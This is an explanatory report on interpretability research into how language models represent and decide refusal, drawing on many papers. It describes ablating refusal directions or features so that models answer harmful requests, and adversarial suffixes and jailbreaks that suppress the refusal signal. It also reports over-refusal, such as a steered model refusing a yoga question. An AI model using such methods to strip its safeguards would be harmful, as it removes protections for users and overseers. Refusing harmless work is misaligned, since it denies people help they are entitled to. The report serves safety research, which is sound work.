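# How format, style and policy are separated inside language models that refuse or comply with requests

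## What are format, style and policy in a model's response?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a given text, one small piece at a time. Companies train their public models to follow instructions and to decline some, such as requests for help with a crime. Interpretability researchers look inside these networks for the parts that produce a given behaviour. Refusal is well suited to this research because it is easy to provoke and seems easy to recognise.

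Refusing a request involves identifying what it is, deciding whether to carry it out, and producing a reply in some wording and layout. Testing whether these are separate inside the network first requires defining some terms.

### Six replies to one request

Suppose a user asks a model, "How do I get into a locked filing cabinet if I don't have the key?" Most people who ask this have lost a key, but a few want someone else's papers. Here are six replies the model might give.

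| Reply | Does it do what the user asked? | Would a search for "I'm sorry" or "I can't" count a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | No | Yes |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't explain how to get past a lock, since I don't know whose cabinet it is." | No | Yes |
| "Look for the code stamped on the face of the lock. The manufacturer will sell you a matching key." | Yes | No |
| "B" (to a version of the question with four lettered options) | Yes | No |
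| "I can't encourage getting past locks. Still, the manufacturer will sell you a matching key if you send the code stamped on the face." | Yes | Yes |
| "Happy to help with your cabinet! Locks are a job for a professional, though, so do call a locksmith." | No | No |

The *policy decision* is whether a response does what the user asked, does part of it, or declines, whatever words it uses. This definition groups the cheerful reply about the locksmith with the two blunt refusals, and the bare letter with the full answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Their coders check whether the response delivers what was requested and ignore any stated agreement or refusal, because it often doesn't match what is delivered. Two people who coded 100 responses this way agreed on every one. An automated judge with the same codebook rated 3,200 responses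 by 16 models to harmful prompts and found full compliance in 17%, partial compliance in 4% and none in 77% (safety filters blocked the rest).

*Style* is how a response expresses its decision: tone, apology, length and the reason it gives. *Format* is layout, such as chat markup, a multiple-choice letter or a fixed prefix. The *opener* is the first word or words, such as "I cannot" or "As of my". Style can vary considerably while the decision stays the same. For one experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the researchers wrote 15 versions of a refusal sentence, some formal and some empathetic, without changing the explanation attached to each. *Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request, so three of the six replies are over-refusals if the cabinet belongs to the user.

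The phrase search in the last column finds the correct total of three refusals, but only because it misclassifies two replies and the errors cancel. In real data, the errors may not cancel. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that a phrase list caught only 36% of the refusals among 50 hand-labelled responses to harmful instructions, with no false alarms. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), the patterns counted more refusals than human annotators did, and matched the majority view of three annotators on 80% of 200 responses. The position of a phrase explains some of these errors. In the hand audit in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), all 54 matches at the start of a response were real refusals, while the four false alarms came from phrases in the middle of substantive answers. Phrase lists also become outdated. Li and colleagues found apologies in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and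 Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in only 0 to 4% by early 2026.

Replies that open helpfully and then decline seem to be rare. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, checked the refusals of seven models against lists of known refusal openers. Of the refusals that matched none of these openers, only 4.3% opened as if complying. Most of the others deflected, pushed back or used refusal wording not on the lists.

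Researchers disagree about how to classify an answer that begins with a disclaimer. Li and colleagues' rule counts it as compliance. The judging instructions in *ALTSTEER* (2026) classify it as a partial refusal, and those in *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) classify it as an explicit refusal even when everything the user wanted follows. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) gives each response one main label and separately marks mixed responses. Two papers can therefore report different refusal rates for identical text.

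A request has its own format and style, separate from those of the response. A rude question, for example, can get a courteous answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) posed questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge, both with and without four lettered options, rewording them where necessary ("Which of the following genes" became "What genes"). Removing the options changes the format of the request, whereas an instruction to answer with a single letter constrains the format of the response. The options and the instruction usually appear together, but a prompt can list four options and still allow a paragraph or a refusal. If an experiment changes both at once, its results cannot show which one affected the model's decision to refuse or comply.

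### How the first word of a reply comes about

Before the cabinet question reaches the network, software wraps it in a *chat template*, special markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. A tokenizer then cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with a numbered position. The closing markers come after the user's last word, so the network has a few more positions to compute on before the answer starts. According to the post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, removing the markers makes chat models refuse harmful instructions much less often. Its experiments therefore compare the last token of the instruction with the last token of the entire prompt.

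At every position the network maintains a vector, a list of numbers that researchers call the *residual stream*. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that appears in Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has 2,048 numbers in that vector and 28 layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the update at layer $\ell$ as

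$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention part has made its addition. *Attention heads* move information from earlier positions to the current one, so that the last marker of the template can receive what "locked" and "key" contributed further back. The *MLP block* transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. Since every part only adds, the final vector is the starting one plus a long sum of contributions. This is why it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed, even in a model like Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 of them.

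After the last layer, the network compares the vector at the final position with every token in its vocabulary (about 152,000 in Qwen3-1.7B) and gives each token $y$ a score $z_y$. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}.$$

If "I", "Look" and "B" had scores of 3, 2 and 0 and every other token had a negligible probability, their probabilities would be about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. The software picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next token.

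Epifantsev and colleagues use the probability of a typical first refusal token, such as "I", as a proxy for refusal. But "I" can begin either "I can't" or "I would start with the code on the lock". Even a longer opener does not guarantee a refusal. When Kazei forced a refusal opener on Qwen3-1.7B, only about a third of the responses ended up as refusals.

### Directions, and what one can do with them

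A *direction* is an arrow in the space of these vectors. Much of this research relies on the working assumption that some concepts correspond to directions, and that the strength of such a concept is how far a vector extends along its arrow.

Suppose that, at some layer and position, a model's activations average (5, 6) over the prompts it refuses and (2, 2) over the prompts it answers. The *difference in means* is (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, gives a direction of length one, $\hat r = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. A direction along which refused and answered requests differ is called a *refusal direction*, and changing the activations along a single such direction can be enough to change whether the model complies.

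Suppose the cabinet question has the vector $h = (2, 1)$. Its extent along the direction is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$. The answered prompts average 2.8 and the refused ones 7.8. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). The simplest probe here would use a threshold halfway between the two averages, at 5.3. Because 2.0 is below 5.3, it would predict that the model will answer.

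*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs. With a multiple of 5,

$$h + 5\hat r = (2,1) + (3,4) = (5,5),$$

and the extent along $\hat r$ rises from 2.0 to 7.0, well into refusal territory. Projecting the direction out subtracts exactly what the vector has along it:

$$h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r = (2,1) - 2.0 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.8,\ -0.6).$$

The extent is now $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. Both operations leave the part of the vector at right angles to $\hat r$ unchanged. The answered prompts average 2.8, well above zero, so projecting out the direction does not restore a normal "will answer" state, and the resulting vector may be unlike any the model has processed.

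Projecting out is one form of *ablation*, which means removing the contribution of a direction, a feature or an attention head to see what depends on it. For a head, Epifantsev and colleagues replace its output with zeros or with an average over other prompts. *Activation interchange* instead swaps in the activation the same component produced on a matched prompt, such as a harmless counterpart of a harmful request. This is less disruptive because the substitute is a value the network does produce.

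A difference in means requires someone to decide in advance which two groups to compare. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does without that. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary,

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i\, d_i, \quad \text{with most } z_i = 0.$$

Each dictionary entry is a *feature*, with an activation strength $z_i$ and a direction $d_i$ that it writes. The cabinet vector equals 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) plus 1.0 × (0.8, −0.6), so a dictionary containing those two directions could describe it with two active features. Researchers name a feature by reading the text that activates it most strongly. Kazei's analysis of Qwen3-1.7B found features for refusal openers, apology, hedging and official-sounding language. Such names are guesses until someone changes the feature and observes the effect on the output.

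### Present is not the same as used

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that later layers use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a simple example. A toy network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three internal units, which hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output copies the middle unit and ignores the other two. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit to any other value leaves the output at 9.

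Similarly, *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes four full-sized models in which a probe could tell politically sensitive prompts from neutral ones with 93.8 to 99.0% accuracy, even on a political category held out of the probe's training. The models' answers in Chinese still differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda in 94% of cases, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers in 88%. All four models represented whether a prompt was politically sensitive, but that did not determine how they answered.

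Evidence that a model uses a direction therefore has to come from changing that direction. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for such tests, and these hypotheses sometimes fail. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models that handle images and text. Probes were informative in both, but intervening along one direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points only in Chameleon-7B. The effect in BAGEL was −7.3 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

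Interventions also have limits. If ablation changes nothing, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out. Steering can change the behaviour by moving several features at once, or through a pathway the model does not normally use. And a direction that can switch refusal on and off may be only part of how the network represents refusal.

### Other names, and blurred edges

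This report uses the division into policy, style and format to sort evidence. Nobody designed these networks with three separate parts, and the papers use different categories. Li and colleagues separate the stated reason from the wording, while this report counts both as style. Frank distinguishes detection, routing and policy. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any structure in the activations that tracks and influences a concept, whether or not a sparse autoencoder found it.

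"Refusal" can mean declining a request or just producing the words of a refusal. A reader commenting on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* asked what "refusal rate" meant in a test where the model had to answer "No" or "Certainly". The reply was that it meant the rate of "No", and that the refusal direction may work in a fairly shallow way, by making the model produce refusal words. The reader's objection was fair, because a model that answers "No" to a yes-or-no question has not declined anything.

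The parts may also overlap in the network. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering models along 11 refusal directions on harmful prompts that they already refused. The directions produced different mixes of reasons and framings, so vectors associated with refusal also carry some style. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a clearer separation. Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds share a common commitment to decline, and the features specific to each kind emerge sharply only in the final layers.

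## How small an intervention changes whether a model complies?

### One direction, removed and added

The best-known answer dates from 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a change along one direction of the residual stream could switch refusal off or on in 13 open chat models. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each one, the researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference in means:

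$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the residual-stream vector for prompt $t$ at one place in the network. Different places give different vectors, so the researchers tried many candidates on a further 32 prompts of each kind and kept the one that changed refusal most while disturbing other behaviour least. The "single direction" is therefore the best of a large set, but the evidence for it comes from prompts the researchers did not use to choose it.

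Adding $r$ to the activations of a harmless request shifts them by exactly the difference between the harmless and harmful averages, so an average harmless request ends up at the harmful average. The researchers also ran the opposite test, in which they ablated $r$ throughout the run so that no part of the network could use it.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions and few of 100 everyday ones. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals, and the models gave harmful answers instead. Adding the direction made them refuse everyday requests too. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

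The evidence is stronger for removal than for addition. Both experiments counted refusals using a list of phrases, which is an imperfect measure. For the harmful instructions, a separate classifier also judged whether the text was harmful, so a model that dropped "I'm sorry" and then changed the subject would not have counted as complying. That classifier helps little with the yoga request, where a refusal and a full answer are equally safe, so the evidence for addition comes only from the phrase list.

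Arditi and colleagues call the direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". It is necessary in that the models largely stopped refusing when it was removed, and sufficient in that adding it made them refuse requests they would otherwise have answered. Both claims describe the effects of interventions across a set of test prompts, and neither implies that this is the only such direction. If a signal has to pass through two stages in turn, breaking either one stops it, so both are necessary. Sufficiency rules out even less, since many other interventions might also cause a refusal. Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find such a direction. They also leave open what the direction represents. The two sets of prompts differed in harmfulness as well as in whether the models refused them, so the direction could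 represent "harm" or "danger".

Another experiment tested whether the refusal direction matters when nobody edits the activations. It used an adversarial suffix, which is a string, usually meaningless to a human reader, that an attacker optimises and appends to a request so that the model answers it. On 128 harmful instructions, the activations of Qwen 1.8B pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and they still did with a random suffix of the same length. With one effective adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless requests, and the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. At least one way of getting compliance through text alone therefore affects the same direction that the researchers edited by hand. Steering experiments cannot show this because they edit the activations directly,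 though the evidence here comes from a single suffix on a single small model.

### Whole cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) defined a refusal direction by its effects instead of by averaging. Adding more of it must steadily raise the probability of refusal. Ablating it must make the model answer harmful prompts it used to refuse, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. They searched for vectors with these properties using gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each number of the vector affects the output. They used models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

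The directions from the gradient search had fewer side effects than the difference in means. Ablating the difference in means barely changes most benchmark scores, but it lowers accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy fell from 55.8% to 47.8%, while ablating the gradient-search direction lowered it to 51.4%. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the gradient-search directions. Ablating the difference in means evidently removes something besides refusal.

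The larger finding was that each model has infinitely many such directions. The researchers looked for sets of perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ such that every mixture of them also works:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This set is a *cone*. If $b_1$ points east and $b_2$ points north, the cone contains every direction from east round to north. The coefficients cannot be negative because a step west might work against refusal. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions had little effect, and this happened at lower dimensions in small models. A plausible reason is that small models have a narrower residual stream, with 1,536 numbers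 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 compared with 5,120 in the 14-billion one, although five dimensions are a tiny part of either.

A model can have a multidimensional refusal cone and still refuse by a single rule. Suppose a model refuses whenever two numbers in its residual stream add up to more than 4, and a harmful request sets both to 3, for a total of 6. Erasing either number leaves 3, and erasing the direction halfway between them leaves 0. Erasing any direction in the quarter-plane between the two leaves at most 3, so they all pass the ablation test, and adding any of them raises the total. These directions therefore form a two-dimensional refusal cone.

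### When are two directions independent?

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether perpendicular vectors might still belong to one mechanism. Ablating one direction doesn't immediately change the component along a perpendicular one. For example, erasing the cabinet vector's component of 2.0 along (0.6, 0.8) leaves its component of 1.0 along (0.8, −0.6) unchanged. But a later layer can make one component depend on the other. If the next layer adds half of the first component to the second, the second becomes 2.0 in a normal run but stays at 1.0 in the ablated run.

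Refusal directions in real models can affect each other even when they are perpendicular. In a test on 128 harmful instructions, ablating the difference-in-means direction weakened a perpendicular refusal direction in later layers, and ablating that second direction weakened the first.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, *representational independence*. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way regardless of their lengths. Directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $\ell$ under study,

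$$\cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, u\big) = \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{\text{without } v}, u\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}, v\big) = \cos\big(x^{(\ell)}_{\text{without } u}, v\big),$$

where $x^{(\ell)}_{\text{without } v}$ is the activation in a run with $v$ ablated. In words, erasing one direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other, at that layer or any later one. In practice the search penalises differences between the two sides, so the equality is approximate.

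Several directions met this standard relative to both the difference in means and one another. Each changed refusal more than a random direction, though the effect shrank with every new direction found. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had a larger effect than ablating one, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers gave no such gain. The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal.

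The evidence may not support that conclusion. In the toy model with the threshold of 4, both numbers feed the same sum, even though erasing one need not affect the other and erasing both lowers the total more than erasing either alone. The experiments do establish that refusal has several separate contributors, but these may combine before the model commits to an answer. The searches that found the directions also all used the same target texts, which the researchers had generated using the difference in means, and they list this as a limitation.

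Text alone can also weaken one of these independent directions. When adversarial suffixes were optimised to suppress it, the direction weakened and the model complied 36% of the time. Nobody knows how much ordinary prompts move it.

### One feature and its side effects

A direction found by averaging or by search has no label, whereas SAE features come with examples of text that activates them. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a single feature could control refusal as the refusal direction does. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, with a dictionary of 24,576 features. They recorded which features were active while the model refused a single request for a weapon-making manual, and found fewer than 100 that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They amplified candidates from this group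 and kept the one that raised refusals most reliably.

The table compares the intervention at a lower and a higher strength with the unmodified model and a version given a written instruction to consider safety first. The harmful and safe prompts come from the WildGuard test set. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

| | Unmodified | Written safety instruction | Feature, lower strength | Feature, higher strength |
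|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering one feature out of 24,576 was enough to raise refusals of harmful prompts by more than 30 percentage points. The effect generalised from one request about a weapon to many kinds of harm, and to attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Steering also increased refusals of safe prompts, which is a familiar side effect, and reduced general ability, which is stranger. Over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores, because O'Brien and colleagues found no case of the model refusing an exam question. On MMLU, the steered model chose the letter C far more often than any other.

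The drop in benchmark scores seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value on every input, rather than from refusal sharing machinery with arithmetic. The researchers also amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which made the model bring up philosophers whatever the question, and this could lower scores even more than amplifying the refusal feature did. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar trade-off, with refusals of harmful prompts rising from 59.8% to 80.0% and MMLU accuracy falling from 68.0% to 59.1%.

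The feature can cause refusals, but steering it also makes the model worse at school mathematics, so the steered model is in a state it would not reach on its own. Some of the extra refusals may be part of the same general disturbance, which limits what we can conclude about the mechanism from this experiment.

*Single Feature Tips the Balance* (2025), a workshop paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, is more encouraging. It reports that intervening on one SAE feature reduces over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability, and does so better than earlier methods that edit whole directions. It also sorts features into those associated with harmful compliance, safe compliance and triggers for refusal. These findings do not necessarily conflict with the Phi-3 results. A model that wrongly refuses a harmless request is probably already close to complying,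 so a small intervention may be enough, whereas O'Brien and colleagues were trying to keep the model refusing prompts designed to make it comply.

### Looking upstream

The refusal direction must itself come from somewhere. One analysis of Gemma-2-2B worked backwards from it. Write $R = \hat r \cdot h$ for how far a later activation extends along the refusal direction. The gradient $\nabla_x R$ says how $R$ responds to small changes in an earlier activation $x$, and for an SAE feature with direction $d_i$, the product

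$$d_i \cdot \nabla_x R$$

estimates how much a little more of that feature would raise $R$. A large positive value marks a feature that should push the model towards refusal, and a large negative value marks one that should push it away.

The test prompt was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which Gemma normally answers. The features with the highest values concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while those with the most negative values included greetings, farewells and friendly social gestures. When the researchers added one of the highest-valued features to the model's activations, the model refused on grounds that matched the feature's topic. Similarly, adding a feature for infectious disease made the model refuse a question about a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, citing a dangerous pathogen. For a question about getting a client to pay, one of the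 top features concerned scams. Randomly chosen features changed $R$ much less.

Two details make this experiment more informative than ordinary steering. First, it changed activations only at the prompt positions, so it altered how the model represented the request without directly steering the words of the reply. Second, adding the refusal direction itself produced a refusal with different content. The model's stated reason therefore seems to depend on what lies upstream of that direction, while the direction carries something more general.

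However, there are only three examples, and the researchers wrote all three prompts to lie close to the border between answering and refusing. They don't expect such readable features for prompts far from it. A matching explanation is also weak evidence of how the model reached its decision, because chat models readily justify a refusal that someone has forced on them, as Gemma did with yoga.

### Features that wake when others are silent

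The experiments on Phi-3 and on the hugging prompt both test whether adding a feature is enough to cause refusal. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) looked for features that are necessary for refusal. They used 861 harmful prompts on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with an existing collection of SAEs for each model. For each prompt, they searched for a small set of features that made the model comply when ablated together, and used a classifier to check that the answer was harmful.

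Across all prompts, the sets contained 110 different features for Llama and 2,538 for Gemma. Ablating the sets produced harmful answers on 70% of prompts with Llama and 33% with Gemma. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features did so on no prompts with Llama and five prompts with Gemma, so the effect depended on which features were ablated. However, the search selected features by their effect on the probability that the reply begins with "I", so it could miss features that matter only later in the reply.

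For comparison, Prakash and colleagues also ablated features chosen for being active during a refusal, which was the first step in the Phi-3 study. This changed the outcome on at most 10% of prompts for Gemma and 7% for Llama, so most features that are active during a refusal are not necessary for it.

Many of the features in the supposedly critical sets were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them (77 of 110 for Llama and 1,656 of 2,538 for Gemma). Although ablating a feature that is already at zero should do nothing, leaving the inactive features out of the ablation reduced the number of harmful answers from about 600 to 372 for Llama and from about 280 to 103 for Gemma. The researchers' explanation is that ablating the active features lets the dormant ones switch on and take over, a kind of self-repair called the *hydra effect*.

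Redundancy can mislead a search for the smallest set of features. Suppose feature A responds to harmful requests and causes refusal. Feature B can do the same, but A normally keeps it at zero. Feature C, earlier in the network, provides input to both.

- In a normal run B is inactive, so a list of active features omits it.
- Ablating A wakes B and the model still refuses, as if A had no role.
- Ablating A and B together gives compliance.
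- Ablating C alone also gives compliance, and {C} is the smallest set that works, although A and B cause every refusal this model produces.

A minimal set is the smallest intervention that interrupts a process. It may leave out most of the parts that carry out the process, and other sets may work equally well. In Llama, for example, a second search looked for features that interact with the first group. Ablating only the new features it found changed the outcome on 330 of the 372 prompts where ablating the active features of the first group had worked. The two groups were connected, since ablating the new features switched off 12% of the active features in the first group and cut the activation of the rest by 81% on average. In Gemma, ablating the new features alone worked on only eight prompts and left the first group almost unchanged. Prakash and colleagues read this as a sign that refusal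 is more diffuse in Gemma.

In Llama, 74% of the dormant features became active on template tokens once the first group was ablated, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the whole text. Attention only looks backwards, so a feature that becomes active there cannot be responding to the request, and the ablation must have activated it. Later positions do read from the opening marker, so the feature can still affect the reply. When the researchers forced such features on in Gemma during a harmless question about meditation, the model called meditation harmful and, at higher values, refused to answer. In Llama, the same treatment produced broken sentences with stray instances of "no". Some of these features can evidently promote refusal, but it is less clear that they form a reserve system for harmful requests rather than being another consequence of putting the network in an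 unusual state.

### How much depends on the dictionary

The counts of 110 and 2,538 depend on the two sets of SAEs as well as on the two models. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) measured how much an SAE's training text matters. They trained two SAEs on the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same number of features, settings and amount of text. One was trained on web text and the other on conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers then tried to rebuild the refusal direction from a few features of each SAE.

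A single feature from the chat-trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) did as well as about 32 from the web-trained one. It was active mainly on the template markers at the end of harmful requests, just before the refusal begins. The closest feature in the web-trained SAE responded to words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared. Ablating the chat-trained feature reduced refusals slightly more than ablating the refusal direction itself, while ablating the web-trained feature was less effective. The two SAEs scored similarly on ordinary measures of quality. On chat text, one explained 81% of the variation in the activations and the other 75%.

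SAEs trained on web text probably recover the refusal direction less well because web text contains plenty of writing about harm but few instructions to cause it. Using one of an SAE's limited entries for something so rare helps little. The training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chat data with the activations of the *base model*, the network before it learned to be an assistant, recovered the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model's own activations. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE of each kind, on one very small model, so the sizes of these effects could easily change.

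They also mention that representing the refusal direction takes many features in a published Gemma Scope SAE, which was trained on Gemma-2-2B's activations on general text. Prakash and colleagues also used Gemma Scope SAEs, so the 2,538 features may reflect how those SAEs divide up refusal as much as how Gemma performs it. The features an SAE learns also depend partly on chance. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

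The automated descriptions of the critical features don't help much either. They were mostly about punctuation and programming, and only some mentioned harm or violence. Three people tried to use the descriptions and example texts to match features with kinds of harm, and their majority answer agreed with the features' actual activity 13% of the time.

### Neurons instead of learned features

In late 2026 several groups argued for going back to the network's own units, its neurons. A *neuron* here is one hidden unit of an MLP block. It computes a single number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream. Like an SAE feature, it therefore has an activation and a direction that it writes, but finding it doesn't require training a dictionary.

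Researchers had turned away from neurons because many of them respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs several concepts into each. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its classic examples. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire found that neurons were sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. According to testingthewaters (2026) in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the Goodfire team found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

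*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) focuses on what a neuron writes rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of a Gospel, so its effect is consistent even though the questions are unrelated. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that, for safety work, neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

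*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features can, so using neurons doesn't obviously require more units. Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* reports that as few as eight pairs of contrasting prompts can identify the neurons behind a behaviour, and that steering those neurons left MMLU scores unchanged at every strength tested. In Phi-3 Mini, by contrast, amplifying one SAE feature nearly halved the score. But the two results come from different models and interventions, so they don't show that neurons are better than SAE features for controlling refusal.

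Using neurons instead of SAE features removes the dependence on the SAE's training text, but the results still depend on the choice of contrasting prompts, and redundancy is still a problem. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and there is no reason to expect refusal to be more fragile. A short list of refusal neurons would be open to the same doubts as a short list of features.

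Nous Research also steered base models in the same way, and their behaviour hardly changed. But Kissane and colleagues had found a feature in a base model's activations that lined up well with the refusal direction of its chat version. The two results come from different methods, and they are compatible if a network can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones before assistant training, and that training then attaches refusal to the distinction.

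## Is recognising a harmful request the same as deciding to refuse it?

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so it could reflect recognition of harm, a decision to refuse, or both. Separating these requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### The same request at two positions

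In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (NeurIPS 2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues studied harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. They used chat models from the Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each request, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, they checked whether the requests they were studying were closer to a cluster of harmful requests that the model refused or a cluster of harmless requests that it answered.

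At the end of the instruction, the vectors for requests tended to group by harmfulness, whatever the model went on to do. At the end of the prompt, they tended to group by whether the model refused. If a model wrongly refuses to help the owner of the locked filing cabinet, the vector would probably lie nearer the harmless cluster at the end of the instruction and nearer the refused cluster a few tokens later. If the model answers a harmful request, the vector would lie nearer the harmful cluster at first and then nearer the cluster of requests the model answers.

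When the researchers checked neighbouring positions, they found the harmfulness pattern only at the last token of the instruction. The direction for harmfulness also varied from one category of risk to another, while refusal looked much the same across categories. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an analysis of another open model, similarly found that subcategories of harm share a structured region of the activation space but not a single direction.

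The separation helps to explain some *jailbreaks*, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The refusal signal was low on these prompts, but the harmfulness signal stayed high on some of them. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from that signal and tested it on prompts that had used persuasion to get Qwen2 to comply. It classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

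However, closeness to a cluster, like a successful probe, does not show whether the model uses the information.

### Turning the question round

To test causation, the researchers defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular. But adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so ordinary steering doesn't distinguish them.

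The *reply inversion task* gets round this by making the two directions favour different answers:

1. Put the request into a description, such as "User wants to make a cake."
2. Ask whether the prompt could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Record the answer without steering.
4. Steer along one direction and see whether the answer changes.

In an ordinary conversation, recognising harm and producing refusal words both lead to "Sorry". Here, recognising harm should lead to "Certainly", while a push towards refusal words should lead to "No". These are the typical answers:

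| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

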